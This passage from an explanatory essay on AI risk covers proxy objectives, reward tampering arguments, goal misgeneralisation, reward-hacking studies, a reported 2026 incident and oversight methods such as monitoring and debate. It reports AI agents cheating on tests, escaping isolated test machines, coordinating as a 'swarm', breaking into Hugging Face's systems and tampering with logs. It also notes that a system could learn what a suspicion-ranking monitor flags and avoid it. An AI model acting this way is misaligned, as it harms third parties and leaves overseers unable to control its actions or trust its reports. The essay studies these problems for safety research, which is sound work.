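The left side is the information, in bits, that the proxy $\hat r$ contains about the true preferences $r^*$. On the right, $p_{\text{att}}(o)$ is the average chance that a capable agent could bring about outcome $o$ if it tried, and the formula uses the most attainable outcome. The last factor measures how much a coin that lands heads with probability $V^\dagger$ differs from one that lands heads with probability $\overline{V}+\overline{\sigma}/2$. This difference grows as good outcomes become rarer. If the two probabilities are 0.5 and 0.001, it is about 4 bits. If the most attainable outcome then has a one-in-a-billion chance, the objective needs at least 4 billion bits, or about half a gigabyte.

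The attainability factor is included because the author has to plan for outcomes that turn out to be impossible. Suppose a woman sends a friend to a second-hand bookshop to buy her a present, and each title has a one in a thousand chance of being in stock. She can easily name one book she would like, but she would have to name about a thousand before she could expect the shop to have one.

Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying a single outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that the author might have to specify millions or billions of outcomes. This estimate depends on good outcomes being extremely rare. If one outcome in a thousand is good, about 10 bits are enough to pick out a good one, however long its full description. Good outcomes may well be extremely rare among all possible recordings of the future, since almost every possible video is meaningless static.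 But an author could exclude static in a few words, and the assumption that rewards are independent does not allow for this.

A second theorem relaxes the assumption by dividing outcomes into known groups, where people value all the outcomes in a group equally. Judging one outcome then reveals the value of every outcome in its group but nothing about other groups. The bound has the same form, but it uses the attainability of a group instead of a single outcome.

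Marklund and colleagues doubt that this helps much, because similar outcomes are probably about equally attainable. In the extreme case, either every outcome in a group is attainable or none is. The bookshop would then stock either every detective novel or none, and "any detective novel" would be no easier to find than a single title. But if there are a thousand detective novels and the shop independently has a 1-in-1,000 chance of stocking each, the chance of finding at least one is 63%. The attainability factor falls from 1,000 to about 1.6. The estimate of billions therefore depends heavily on how varied equally valued outcomes are, which the theorem does not establish.

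If the author can't supply enough information, the remaining option is to make the agent less capable. Marklund and colleagues prove that this can work, and call the result Goldilocks' law. They start from the policies that look best without any information and penalise the agent for moving away from them. As long as some of these policies turn out better than others, some combination of objective and penalty strength does better than $V_0$, however few bits the objective contains. In the example of the school that started with too much music, the agent helped at first and did harm only once it had added more than half an hour of reading. Developers already do something similar when they keep a language model close to its original version or stop its training early.

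The theorem does not provide a way to find the right strength. In the school, someone who could observe the pupils would stop the agent when the value reached 2. In an environment that people cannot assess, they would see only the proxy, which keeps rising. Limiting capability also makes such a system less able to do things that people can't, which is part of the reason for using it. Marklund and colleagues therefore see more promise in updating the objective as the agent works, so that the objective is no longer fixed.

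### What simple models leave out

All these results come from simplified models, and it is hard to know how much we can learn from them about the real world. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) examine this difficulty for a more extreme claim, that virtually any goal, "pursued to the extreme, will result in the extinction of humanity". They take no position on whether the claim is true, but ask what a model would have to include to test the usual argument for it.

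They compare this to a dispute about a rocket. Bob says that Alice's rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves. A model in which the Moon stays still cannot test his argument, no matter how precise it is otherwise.

The argument for extinction is that people cannot fully specify their values, an agent with a mistaken goal has reason to take the world apart for resources, people depend on that world, and a powerful agent can get around any restrictions. A model that tests this argument must not simply label actions "help" and "harm", because the argument depends partly on how hard such things are to define. The agent must be able to dismantle almost any part of the environment, and human extinction must be a possible outcome. The model must also include at least one way the agent might escape its restrictions, such as manipulating others, copying itself, disabling safeguards or using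 effects its designers did not know about. It must be a serious attempt to represent reality, and anyone who wants a proof must be able to work out the best strategies.

Each requirement makes the model more complicated and therefore harder to solve. The school and cleaning robot examples immediately fail the requirements. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the attributes are predefined units of what people value, and nothing can be broken into smaller parts. Marklund and colleagues assign a reward to each outcome directly, without describing what happens in it. These models show how a proxy can fail and what makes the failure worse, but not how likely a real system is to fail this way.

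### Objectives meant to avoid these failures

An objective's author could score actions instead of outcomes. Marklund and colleagues' theorems do not cover such an objective. Neither do Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's, which concern objectives that depend only on the state of the world. Skalse and colleagues' theorem does cover it, because their rewards can depend on the action as well as the state.

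Scoring actions works best where people know which actions are good. At TCV, nobody could tell whether a voltage was right without looking at what the plasma did next. People can still forbid certain actions, such as exceeding a coil's current limit. But as Kovarik and colleagues point out, a rule about the agent's own actions does not automatically cover what it builds or what it persuades others to do.

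Two of Conitzer's memoirs show the harm that could come from allowing only familiar actions. In one, the humans learn to recognise a deadly fungus but keep building bridges because that is what the ants understand. In another, the humans are allowed to lead infected ants away from the colony but not to develop an antifungal treatment. In both, many colonies die of an infection that the humans could have stopped.

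Another approach is to penalise the agent for bringing about unfamiliar states. Suppose the school's agent loses points equal to the square of the number of hours it moves. It will then move about 14 minutes, and the loss to the pupils will be about 0.65% instead of 29%. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the agent can keep everything the objective leaves out unchanged, and the author has valued the rest correctly, then any increase in the objective's score is a real improvement. Their theorem about unlimited damage then no longer applies. But they concede that it is hard to make an agent preserve many things that nobody has written down.

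It is also hard to penalise harmful novelty without penalising useful novelty. In another of Conitzer's memoirs, the ant hill is sacred and the humans may not change it. The humans fill the galaxy with laboratories devoted to protecting the ants, who stay on Earth and never learn what a planet is. The rule prevents the ants from living on other planets in slightly different hills, which they might have liked.

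Bounded goals avoid Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem in a different way, because the theorem requires an objective whose score always rises with more of what it mentions. The school could ask for 66 minutes of reading and give no credit for more. *dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* makes the related point that Russell's claim is less obvious when variables only have to reach plausible values. But a day with two hours of reading satisfies the bounded goal just as well as one with 66 minutes, so the agent has no reason to prefer the harmless option. Marklund and colleagues' first theorem also applies, since a bounded goal is still a way of scoring outcomes.

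As the title of that post implies, making a result more certain can also be dangerous. An agent that has to make exactly 100 widgets may be 99.9% sure that it has done so. If it maximises the probability of success, it still has a reason to recount the widgets, install more cameras and guard the factory.

The most promising reply is that a system may learn human concepts well enough to apply them in situations its instructions don't cover. A language model trained on millions of documents would probably understand what the man with the emails wanted about as well as a judge would. The human chess concepts found in AlphaZero are some evidence that machines can develop such concepts without copying people. This would contradict the assumption in Marklund and colleagues' first theorem that people's views about one outcome reveal nothing about another. Their second theorem would still apply in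 a simplified form, but its bound could be small if each concept covers a wide range of attainable outcomes. Skalse and colleagues' result is unaffected, because a learned objective would still have to rank every policy exactly as people's true preferences do.

Good concepts can extend people's judgments to new situations only if people have relevant judgments to start from. In Conitzer's last memoir, a council of humans tries to work out what ants would want if they understood physics. It decides that some ants should travel at close to the speed of light, so that they can watch other colonies develop faster. Its members disagree about this, and there may be no right answer, because an ant that could understand the question would no longer be much like an ant. If the council instead maximised the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be following its own view of what is good for them.

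The fourth premise therefore holds in only some machine-only environments. A fixed objective can be good enough where people can describe the result they want and the damage they will not accept, as they could with the plasma. It is unreliable where a capable system can sacrifice something the objective leaves out, and it may give no guidance about options its authors could not have understood.

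## Whether a trained system pursues the objective it was given

Suppose a taxi firm wants its passengers to enjoy their journeys, so it pays drivers a bonus based on passengers' ratings. One driver cares whether the passengers enjoy themselves. Another cares only about the ratings. A third just likes to chat, and most passengers have rated him highly for it. All three have excellent ratings, so the firm can't tell them apart until something changes. If a fault in the app lets drivers enter their own ratings, the one who cares only about ratings will do so. If a passenger wants to sleep, the chatty one will keep talking.

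Even a perfect objective gives people control over an AI system only if the system pursues it. A trained system might instead pursue the signal that indicates whether it has met the objective, or something else that happened to earn reward in training.

### When the signal becomes the goal

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an advanced agent that has to learn its goal from rewards would end up interfering with those rewards. Cohen and Hutter give a simple example in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article for general readers in The Conversation. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the world is. A camera points at the display, and the agent's reward is the number the camera records.

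The agent has to work out whether its reward depends on the number on the box or on whatever number is in front of the camera. As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, both theories predict the same rewards. If the agent starts out thinking the box theory is 99 times as likely, it will still think so after a million such observations. To tell the theories apart, it has to make the two numbers differ, for example by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera.

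This could be worth trying even if the agent thinks the camera theory is probably false. Suppose the box usually shows 0.6, and the agent would lose a whole day's reward by running the experiment. If the camera theory is right, the agent can get a reward of 1 a day from then on, a gain of 0.4. If the agent gives the theory a 1% probability, the expected gain is 0.004 for each remaining day, which adds up to more than the lost 0.6 after 150 days. An agent that plans further ahead than that should hold up the paper, and it will then discover that its reward follows the camera.

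A designer could try to explain the goal more clearly, but the agent would receive the explanation through some physical channel too, and the same question could arise about that channel. Cohen and colleagues argue that the agent may conclude that people were pleased by the sending of the reward itself, and that "no observation can refute that".

From then on, the agent's goal is to keep a 1 in the camera's view forever. It can always use more energy to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and people who might move it. The Conversation article concludes that people would compete with it for all the usable energy on Earth, and would lose.

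In a later essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen defends the paper's six assumptions one by one:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its unknown environment at least as well as a person would.
2. It is likely to understand the costs and benefits of learning more, and to act rationally on them.
3. It is unlikely to have a strong initial bias against the theory that its goal concerns the physical signal.
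4. An experiment to separate the two theories costs little according to both.
5. If no conceivable theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less than perfect opponent at a game, if winning is possible.

The first four assumptions give the agent a reason to interfere with its reward, and the other two are needed to show that people could not stop it. Cohen accepts that some of these assumptions can fail. An agent that has only ever seen chessboards would probably believe that reward comes from winning at chess, because a theory about the Earth, a computer and one of its memory cells is far more complicated. That would break the third assumption, though he expects most economically useful agents to need a model of the real world. The fourth can fail if the agent cares only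 about the near future, like the agent in the example when it has less than 150 days to plan for. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) combines a short horizon with a sealed room to remove the incentive to interfere.

Cohen's first assumption includes the claim that the agent will try to maximise its reward, which critics deny. One commenter on Cohen's essay wrote that nobody doubts an advanced agent *could* form the hypothesis. A monk can work out that narcotics would feel better than any meditation he has experienced, and still refuse them because he knows they would change what he cares about. Cohen answered that his assumption covers what the agent *will* do, including deliberately modelling where reward comes from, and regretted that the wording did not make this clear.

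### Goals that happen to earn reward

A system can also learn a goal unrelated to the signal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past monsters and pits to reach a coin. The character always started at the left, and the coin was always at the far right. The agent earned a reward only for getting the coin, and became good at this on many computer-generated levels.

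The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the monsters and jumped the pits, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. It had learned to go right, or something close to that, because in training this had always earned the same reward as getting the coin. When the researchers also moved the coin in a small share of the training levels, the mistake became much less common.

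This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation. The CoinRun agent kept all its skill when the coin moved. If it had started falling into pits instead, people would soon have noticed. The reward wasn't the problem either, because it matched exactly what the researchers wanted. The fix worked because they knew which two goals the agent might have confused. In a machine-only environment, people might not know what to vary.

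Alex Turner, who proved the theorems about power discussed earlier, argues more generally in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that a system trained with reward may not care about reward. The usual training algorithms use reward as a number for adjusting the system's parameters, strengthening whatever processes led to a high reward. If a robot earns reward by putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the processes that made it pick up the rubbish. If it never tampers with the reward during training, training doesn't strengthen a tendency to do so. The robot may come to care about rubbish, tidy floors or the sound of the bin lid without caring about reward.

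Cohen replies that some tasks can't be done well without aiming at reward. One example is an agent placed in a series of unfamiliar video games, with 50 attempts at each. To do well, it has to treat the score as evidence of what counts as success, work out what raises it and do more of that. Cohen sees no reason why an agent that has found this works in new games would not try it elsewhere. A commenter objected that the agent might chase the score because it likes video games or is competitive. Cohen answers that the motive makes no difference, just as people can predict what would happen if Edward Snowden tried to enter the White House without knowing why he wanted to.

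Cohen is right about the games, but the comparison with Snowden assumes that the agent seeks reward everywhere, which Cohen's critics dispute. Someone who plays cards to win does not usually forge the scoresheet, because a forged win isn't what he wants. Cohen's argument is strongest for agents that choose every action by predicting future reward, as AIXI does. Whether it applies to a trained neural network depends largely on what training strengthened. That may include the pursuit of the score, especially if the network was rewarded for cheating during training.

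People are a disputed test case for whether a learner pursues its own reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) recounts that in 1954 researchers used electrodes to stimulate the pleasure centres of rats' brains directly. Most people do not live for such stimulation, and Turner's side takes this as a sign that a learner need not pursue reward. Cohen thinks people are a poor guide because evolution directly gave them many goals, such as sexual attraction, that they do not have to learn from reward. One commenter says Cohen misread his critics, who do allow for reward circuits that genes build in.

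If Turner is right, a system is less likely to seize its reward as an end in itself, but it might still do so for another reason. Turner quotes Quintin Pope's remark that an AI would probably want control of the reward button to prevent its values from being "updated in a way it wouldn't endorse".

Turner's argument also counts against controlling a system through its objective. If reward only strengthens whatever came before it, then a perfectly written objective does the same. People choose the objective, but the training process and the situations the system encounters determine which goal it acquires. So anyone who argues that a system will not tamper with its reward because reward is not its goal cannot also assume that it will pursue the objective the reward was meant to express.

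### From inexact to unsafe

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, reach a similar conclusion without discussing what systems want. They use the term *Objective Satisfaction Assumption* for the belief that training produces a model that satisfies its objective, and argue that this belief is almost certainly false for every real model.

Consider a filter that sorts spam from other email. Suppose the best possible filter would be wrong about 1% of all the emails it will ever receive, since some are ambiguous. The developers choose a certain size of neural network, and the best network of that size is wrong about 1.5%. The extra half a per cent is the *approximation error*. They train on a limited collection of emails, and the network that fits this collection best is wrong about 2.2% of all emails. The extra 0.7% is the *estimation error*. Training does not quite find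 that network, and the one it does find is wrong about 2.5%, so the *optimisation error* is 0.3%. In symbols,

$$e_3-e_0=\underbrace{(e_1-e_0)}_{\text{approximation}}+\underbrace{(e_2-e_1)}_{\text{estimation}}+\underbrace{(e_3-e_2)}_{\text{optimisation}}$$

Each $e$ is an error rate over all emails: $e_0$ for the best possible filter, $e_1$ for the best network of the chosen size, $e_2$ for the one that fits the training emails best, and $e_3$ for the one that training produces. The Objective Satisfaction Assumption holds only if the total is exactly zero.

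The optimisation error can be negative, although Maier and colleagues state that none of the three errors can be. If the developers stop training early, the filter may do worse on the training emails but better on new ones. This does little to support the assumption, because the total error still can't be negative and would be zero only by an extraordinary coincidence.

Estimation error matters most here, because it changes what the system is learning to do. Maier and colleagues give the example of a model that learned to recognise insects from photographs taken in nature. It associated insects with leaves and could fail when an insect appeared against another background. The CoinRun agent made the same kind of mistake. More data can rule out particular confusions, but a finite dataset always leaves others possible.

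A small deviation from the given objective does not by itself make a system dangerous. No bridge matches its drawings exactly, so engineers work out how large a deviation it can tolerate. Maier and colleagues need a reason to think that small deviations become large ones. They find it in recent mathematical work on Goodhart's law, which treats a model's score as the model's true quality plus an error and examines what happens as developers select harder for the score.

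Whether selecting the highest-scoring model also selects for quality depends mainly on whether quality or the error in the score has more extreme values. Suppose a developer trains 10,000 models and keeps the one with the highest score. If quality and error are independent and follow the same bell curve, about half of the winner's lead will come from quality, which will be about 2.7 standard deviations above average. But if one model in a thousand has found a way to fool the test, adding between 50 and 150 standard deviations to its score, there will be about ten such models. The winner will almost certainly be the one whose score is inflated the most, and its quality will be roughly average.

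If errors in the scores are independent of quality, choosing models by score does no worse on average than choosing at random, however large the errors are. Selection does harm when the models with the most inflated scores are also worse than average, perhaps because their behavior raises the score at the expense of the real task. The argument therefore needs a reason to expect high scores and real damage to occur together. Competition for limited resources could be one, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, but it has to be shown for the system in question.

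Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematical results cover only specific families of distributions. They consider the harmful case a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because people's preferences are complicated and the error can grow in any direction the objective leaves open. Their argument that this leads to loss of control also relies on instrumental convergence, which is open to Thorstad's objections. They recommend limiting optimisation, either by stopping training early or by using a smaller model. But they also hold that nobody can find the breaking point in advance, so, like Marklund and colleagues, they have difficulty saying where the limit should be.

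### How often models cheat on tests

Researchers can more easily measure whether present systems pursue the score at the expense of the task. *Reward hacking*, scoring well on an objective in a way its designers did not want, is an old problem. About ten years ago, an agent in a boat-racing game learned to circle through the same few targets for points and never finish the race. Language models now do this in much more complicated settings. Maier and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers told reasoning models to win against a chess program. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 often exploited flaws in the software to register a win once their reasoning indicated that the program was too strong to beat fairly.

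METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that o3 cheated in about 30% of attempts at one set of AI research tasks, but in fewer than 1% of attempts at a larger set of mostly software tasks. In the first set, the model could see the code that would score it. The rate therefore depended on the test as much as on the model, so no single figure can describe how often a model cheats.

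*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removed the need to judge what counts as cheating by altering the tests in ordinary programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. A model could pass only by violating the instructions, so every pass counted as cheating. GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in one version. OpenAI's models cheated much less when they could report that a task was flawed, which suggests that some of the cheating came from having no acceptable way to stop.

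These models seem to understand what people want. A model that edits a test usually has the instructions and can explain them. The most promising defence of fixed objectives in the previous section was that a system might learn human concepts well enough to apply them in new situations. But understanding an objective is clearly not enough if the system pursues a different one.

### The Hugging Face incident

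In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a software weakness and retrieve a hidden answer as proof. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately, on isolated computers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that, without being told to, the agents found ways to exchange messages and get onto the internet, and then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A research model that OpenAI had not planned to release did most of this.

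The research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated independently. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), covers about 1,200 agents, about 700 of which joined the attack. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and OpenAI chose the dates for them to examine.

METR concluded that the agents' attack seemed to come mainly from an interest in how the scorer worked, more than from a wish to steal answers. In July, Fortune (2026) had reported that the agents were looking for solutions in Hugging Face's datasets. But according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked on every task. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it, and even tried to tamper with logs.

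Some agents had read about ExploitGym online and believed that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended weakness, but OpenAI's version did not. Most of the agents had already found the correct answer, many of them days earlier, and nothing they did afterwards earned them any marks.

Turner's explanation fits these cases better than Cohen's prediction does. On Turner's account, training had strengthened a habit of getting past scorers, and the habit persisted where it brought no reward. OpenAI found that attempts to probe hidden files and scoring code had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model, and that training had then reinforced them. In one case, an agent that had to recreate a software package got hold of the original, copied it and received a high reward. The agents did resemble Cohen's prediction in that they formed a theory about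 what produced their score and acted on it at the expense of the task. But a test does not normally change a model's parameters, so they had no reward to gain, and these accounts show no sign that they wanted to secure a high score forever.

Some agents drifted further from their task. They stopped reasoning about their own answers and began collecting access and information for the group, which they called a "swarm" or "collective". One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes. The investigators report that another agent called the activity malicious and refused to take part. Agents built on the same few models pursued the score, the group's aims or neither, depending partly on what they had read from one another. Such a model may not have one goal that it pursues everywhere.

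The difficulty of the tasks probably made matters worse. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. The agents that did most of the damage also used unusually large amounts of reasoning. As in *ImpossibleBench*, these agents faced tasks they could not complete honestly, and they rarely gave up.

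These conditions were far from ordinary use, because OpenAI had asked the models to attack software and had reduced their safeguards to measure what they could do. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) claims that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the activity. However, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants independent researchers to find out what "motives" lay behind the most serious incidents and how training produced those motives. Much of the evidence about training currently comes from the companies.

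The incident is direct evidence for part of the extension step. Agents acted in places their developers had tried to keep them out of, because they thought doing so would help with a task. The incident is not evidence about superhuman systems or machine-only environments, since people work on computer networks every day, and the investigators could read the agents' messages and reconstruct much of what they had done.

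Even so, people were slow to recognise what was happening. The agents began leaving one another messages during training in May, and a team at OpenAI saw some of this activity later that month. The staff who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not understand what it meant, and the tests resumed. The break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July, but OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until 20 July.

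## Overseeing behaviour that humans cannot follow

The fifth premise is that people cannot check or correct what a system does in a machine-only environment. OpenAI took nine days to connect the Hugging Face break-in with its own agents, even though it happened on ordinary computer networks, and oversight may be harder where people can't follow events at all. But people can sometimes oversee a system without following events, if they can tell good results from bad ones and find out early enough to do something about it.

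### When checking is easier than doing

Finding an answer is often much harder than checking one. Someone looking for the prime factors of 8,633 may have to try 23 primes before reaching 89, but anyone can confirm with one multiplication that 89 × 97 = 8,633. Similarly, the researchers at TCV could check the plasma's shape afterwards, although none of them could have chosen the voltages.

Mathematicians can take this furthest. A proof assistant, such as Lean or Coq, is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier steps by fixed rules. Even if the proof is a million lines long and a machine found it by a method nobody understands, people can rely on it, because the part of the program that does the checking is small enough for experts to inspect. They only have to read the statement of the theorem and make sure it is the one they wanted. If they wanted a proof that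 infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, but the machine proved only that there are infinitely many primes, the proof assistant would still accept the proof.

An AI system's recommendations are much harder to check when the harm comes late. A water company might ask a system for a cheaper way to protect its pipes, and the system might recommend a new coating. Engineers can check the price, test the coating in a laboratory and inspect the pipes after a year. But if the coating starts to release something poisonous after 12 years, they may find nothing wrong until then. A company that adopted one such recommendation a week would have adopted more than 600 before it learned the first was a mistake. Chin and colleagues make a similar point about high-level strategic goals, which are very hard to prove wrong when people set them and for a long time afterwards.

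Human engineers make mistakes like this too, but a colleague can follow their reasoning and sometimes spot the mistake in advance. If nobody can follow the system's reasoning, people have to wait for the result to discover the mistake.

### A million actions a day

Even people who recognised every harmful action they looked at could look at only a few. Suppose a system takes a million actions a day, ten of them harmful, and people review 1,000 chosen at random. If they review a fraction $f$ of all the actions and $h$ of the actions are harmful, their chance of seeing at least one harmful action is about

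$$1-(1-f)^h$$

Here $f$ is 0.001 and $h$ is 10, so the chance is about 1%. For a 95% chance, the reviewers would have to review about 26% of all actions, or 259,000 a day. At one minute per action, the smaller sample would take two people a working day, and the larger one would take 540 people. If the reviewers recognise only half of the harmful actions they see, they would need to review about 52% of all actions for the same 95% chance.

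If the harm keeps recurring, reviewers are more likely to see it the longer they keep checking. With a 1% chance of seeing a harmful action each day, they have an even chance of seeing one within 69 days and a 97% chance within a year. By then, the system will have taken 3,650 harmful actions. That might be acceptable if each one is a rude email, but not if a single one can do permanent damage.

Reviewers can do much better if another machine ranks the actions by how suspicious they seem. Suppose each harmful action independently has an even chance of being in the top 1,000. Two people who review only those 1,000 will see at least one harmful action 99.9% of the time, which is better than 540 people reviewing at random. But they now depend on the ranking machine. If the system being overseen learns which actions that machine ranks as suspicious, the top 1,000 may contain no harmful actions.

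### Requisite variety and the slow chief executive

Chin and colleagues explain what an overseer needs by means of the *law of requisite variety*, which the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby set out in 1956. "Variety" means roughly the number of different states something can be in, or the number of different responses it can make. In a simple version of the law, an operator has $R$ possible responses to $D$ possible disturbances. If two disturbances never lead to the same outcome when the operator responds to them in the same way, the number of different outcomes is at least

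$$\frac{D}{R}$$

For example, an operator with three buttons for 12 kinds of fault will get at least four different outcomes. If only one outcome is acceptable, he needs 12 buttons.

Variety also depends on timing. In one of Chin and colleagues' examples, even a heating system powerful enough for a blizzard will not keep a room warm if its thermostat measures the temperature once a year. In another, a guard on patrol sees an entrance only once every three minutes, which gives an intruder two and a half minutes to force it. A system that acts every millisecond could act 150,000 times in that time. Sheer numbers can also overwhelm an overseer. A company that can easily answer one freedom of information request may miss the legal deadline if it gets 1,000 at once.

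Chin and colleagues distinguish *intrinsic variety*, which is what a system can do, from *effective variety*, which is what it actually does. An inspector who can reject anything but always approves has intrinsic variety but no effective variety. Relying on AI can also reduce what people are able to do. Chin and colleagues cite evidence that doctors who continually used AI during endoscopies became worse at detecting adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

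Ashby's law doesn't rule out people controlling things more complicated than themselves. The simple version above assumes that different disturbances need different responses, but one response can often deal with many. A circuit breaker has only two positions, yet it protects a house from many electrical faults because cutting off the power deals with most of them. An overseer who can switch a system off may likewise need very few other responses. But she has to know when to do it, and switching off has to be safe. Cutting power to an aeroplane's autopilot during a landing, for example, could be dangerous.

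Speed is a more serious difficulty. Aguirre's *Control Inversion* (2025) compares humanity to a chief executive whose rapidly growing company runs fifty times faster than she does. Five working days for her are 250 for her staff, or about a working year. A ten-minute meeting with her takes the company more than eight hours. If she insisted on meeting about one decision for every day of work her staff did, they would spend about half their time waiting for her.

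Aguirre argues that to have meaningful control of a superintelligence, people would have to be able to understand it, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He considers this essentially unattainable on the present course, partly because control would put people in conflict with something faster and more strategic than they are. Even if the system were perfectly aligned, he thinks differences in speed, complexity and depth of thought would make control either impossible or meaningless. He also expects competition to push companies to delegate more and more, since a chief executive who makes her staff wait half the time may lose customers to one who doesn't.

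The comparison is good, but it doesn't show that slow overseers are powerless. Shareholders of a large company may meet only once a year and understand little of what its staff do, but they can still dismiss the directors. This works because auditors, regulators and journalists keep pace with the company and tell shareholders what they need to know. The slow chief executive likewise needs auditors as fast as her staff, and people overseeing a superhuman machine would probably need auditors that are machines too.

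### Machines that argue in front of a judge

The best-known proposal of this kind is *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei put forward in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a person who could not have answered it alone decides which is right. Its proponents hope that defending a lie is harder than exposing one.

For example, a bookkeeping system might report that a million payments add up to a certain total, and a second system might dispute it. The judge asks the first system for a separate total for each half of the payments. If the original total was wrong, either the two new totals don't add up to it, which the judge can see, or at least one of them is wrong too. The second system identifies a wrong half, and the first system divides that half in two again. After 20 rounds, only one payment is left, and the judge compares it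 with the receipt. The judge has then done 20 additions and checked one receipt instead of a million. An honest bookkeeping system will pass this check, and a dishonest one will fail as long as the second system knows where the mistake is.

Irving and his colleagues used complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory different problems take, to show which questions a judge can settle with the help of debate. Their judge has *polynomial* time, meaning that the time available grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. If a single system gives this judge a written proof, the judge can settle only questions in a class called NP, where a correct "yes" has a proof short enough to check. If two systems debate and both argue perfectly, the judge can settle every question in a class called PSPACE, which contains everything a computer could work out with a polynomial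 amount of memory, however long it took. One example is who would win certain board games with perfect play, on a board of any size, if the game is limited to a polynomial number of moves. Most experts believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, although nobody has proved it.

The result depends on the debaters always finding the best argument and the judge never making a mistake. In practice, a dishonest debater might give an argument so long and tangled that the honest one can't find the error, even knowing the argument is wrong. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes two later theoretical versions of debate that address such difficulties. One is meant to make tangled arguments less useful. In the other, an honest debater needs only a polynomial amount of computation, and a dishonest one gains nothing from having exponentially more.

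### How well debate works in practice

A person using an AI system today usually hears from only one model, an arrangement researchers call *consultancy*. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that in several experiments where the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, judges were less accurate under consultancy than under debate. In one of them, the consultant caused many of the human judges' errors by obscuring the relevant evidence.

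*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested whether debate could change people's minds when they started out wrong. The experiment covered ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, and was arranged so that about half the judges began with a false belief about the subject. Someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed, for example, is likely to answer questions about American policy on them incorrectly. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one answer in three short turns. The human judges were right 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards. When judges questioned a single consultant instead, their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference too small to mean much.

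Carro and colleagues see debate as a viable path towards human oversight of more capable systems. Debate did improve judges' accuracy, but the 57.6% they reached is not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. Groups did better when the researchers combined their votes and gave some more weight than others, going from 45.8% to 65.3%. Carro and colleagues also claim that the benefit carried over to related questions that the debaters had not discussed. Accuracy on these rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the difference was not statistically significant, so it may be due to chance.

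Debate was less reliable when weaker AI models were the judges. In one setting, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that fall could be due to chance. When similar judges discussed a question as a group, those in the minority gave up a correct answer more often than a wrong one. In more diverse groups, they gave up a wrong answer more often.

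Elasky and colleagues looked more closely at when debate helps AI judges. One model proposed an answer to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. Hearing from the critic as well as the proposer helped the judge in three of five pairings of strong and weak models. In one of them, the stronger model could solve 62.5% of the puzzles alone and the judge only 12.5%. In the successful pairings, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often.

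In those three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated its criticism as a claim to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less of its own checking after receiving criticism. Further argument after the first criticism made no measurable difference, so most of the benefit came from having a second opinion. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and that they do not know whether the pattern holds for work that is harder to check, such as designing experiments.

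Debate may not be the best format for the weakest judges. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two models work through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. Compared with debate, this helped the weakest judge by 6.3% on average but did slightly worse with two stronger judges.

If developers also train models by rewarding them for winning debates, the models may learn to exploit the judge. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which this happened, even though debate training also improved accuracy in mathematics. But in another experiment they cite, debate training reduced reward hacking compared with a standard method that uses an AI's ratings as the reward.

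All these experiments used questions whose answers the researchers already knew, because they needed those answers to score the judges. In a machine-only environment, there may be no such answers, and the critic has to be competent there too. If the critic and the system it criticises make the same mistakes, or cooperate to deceive the judge, the judge gains little from hearing the critic as well.

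### One generation overseeing the next

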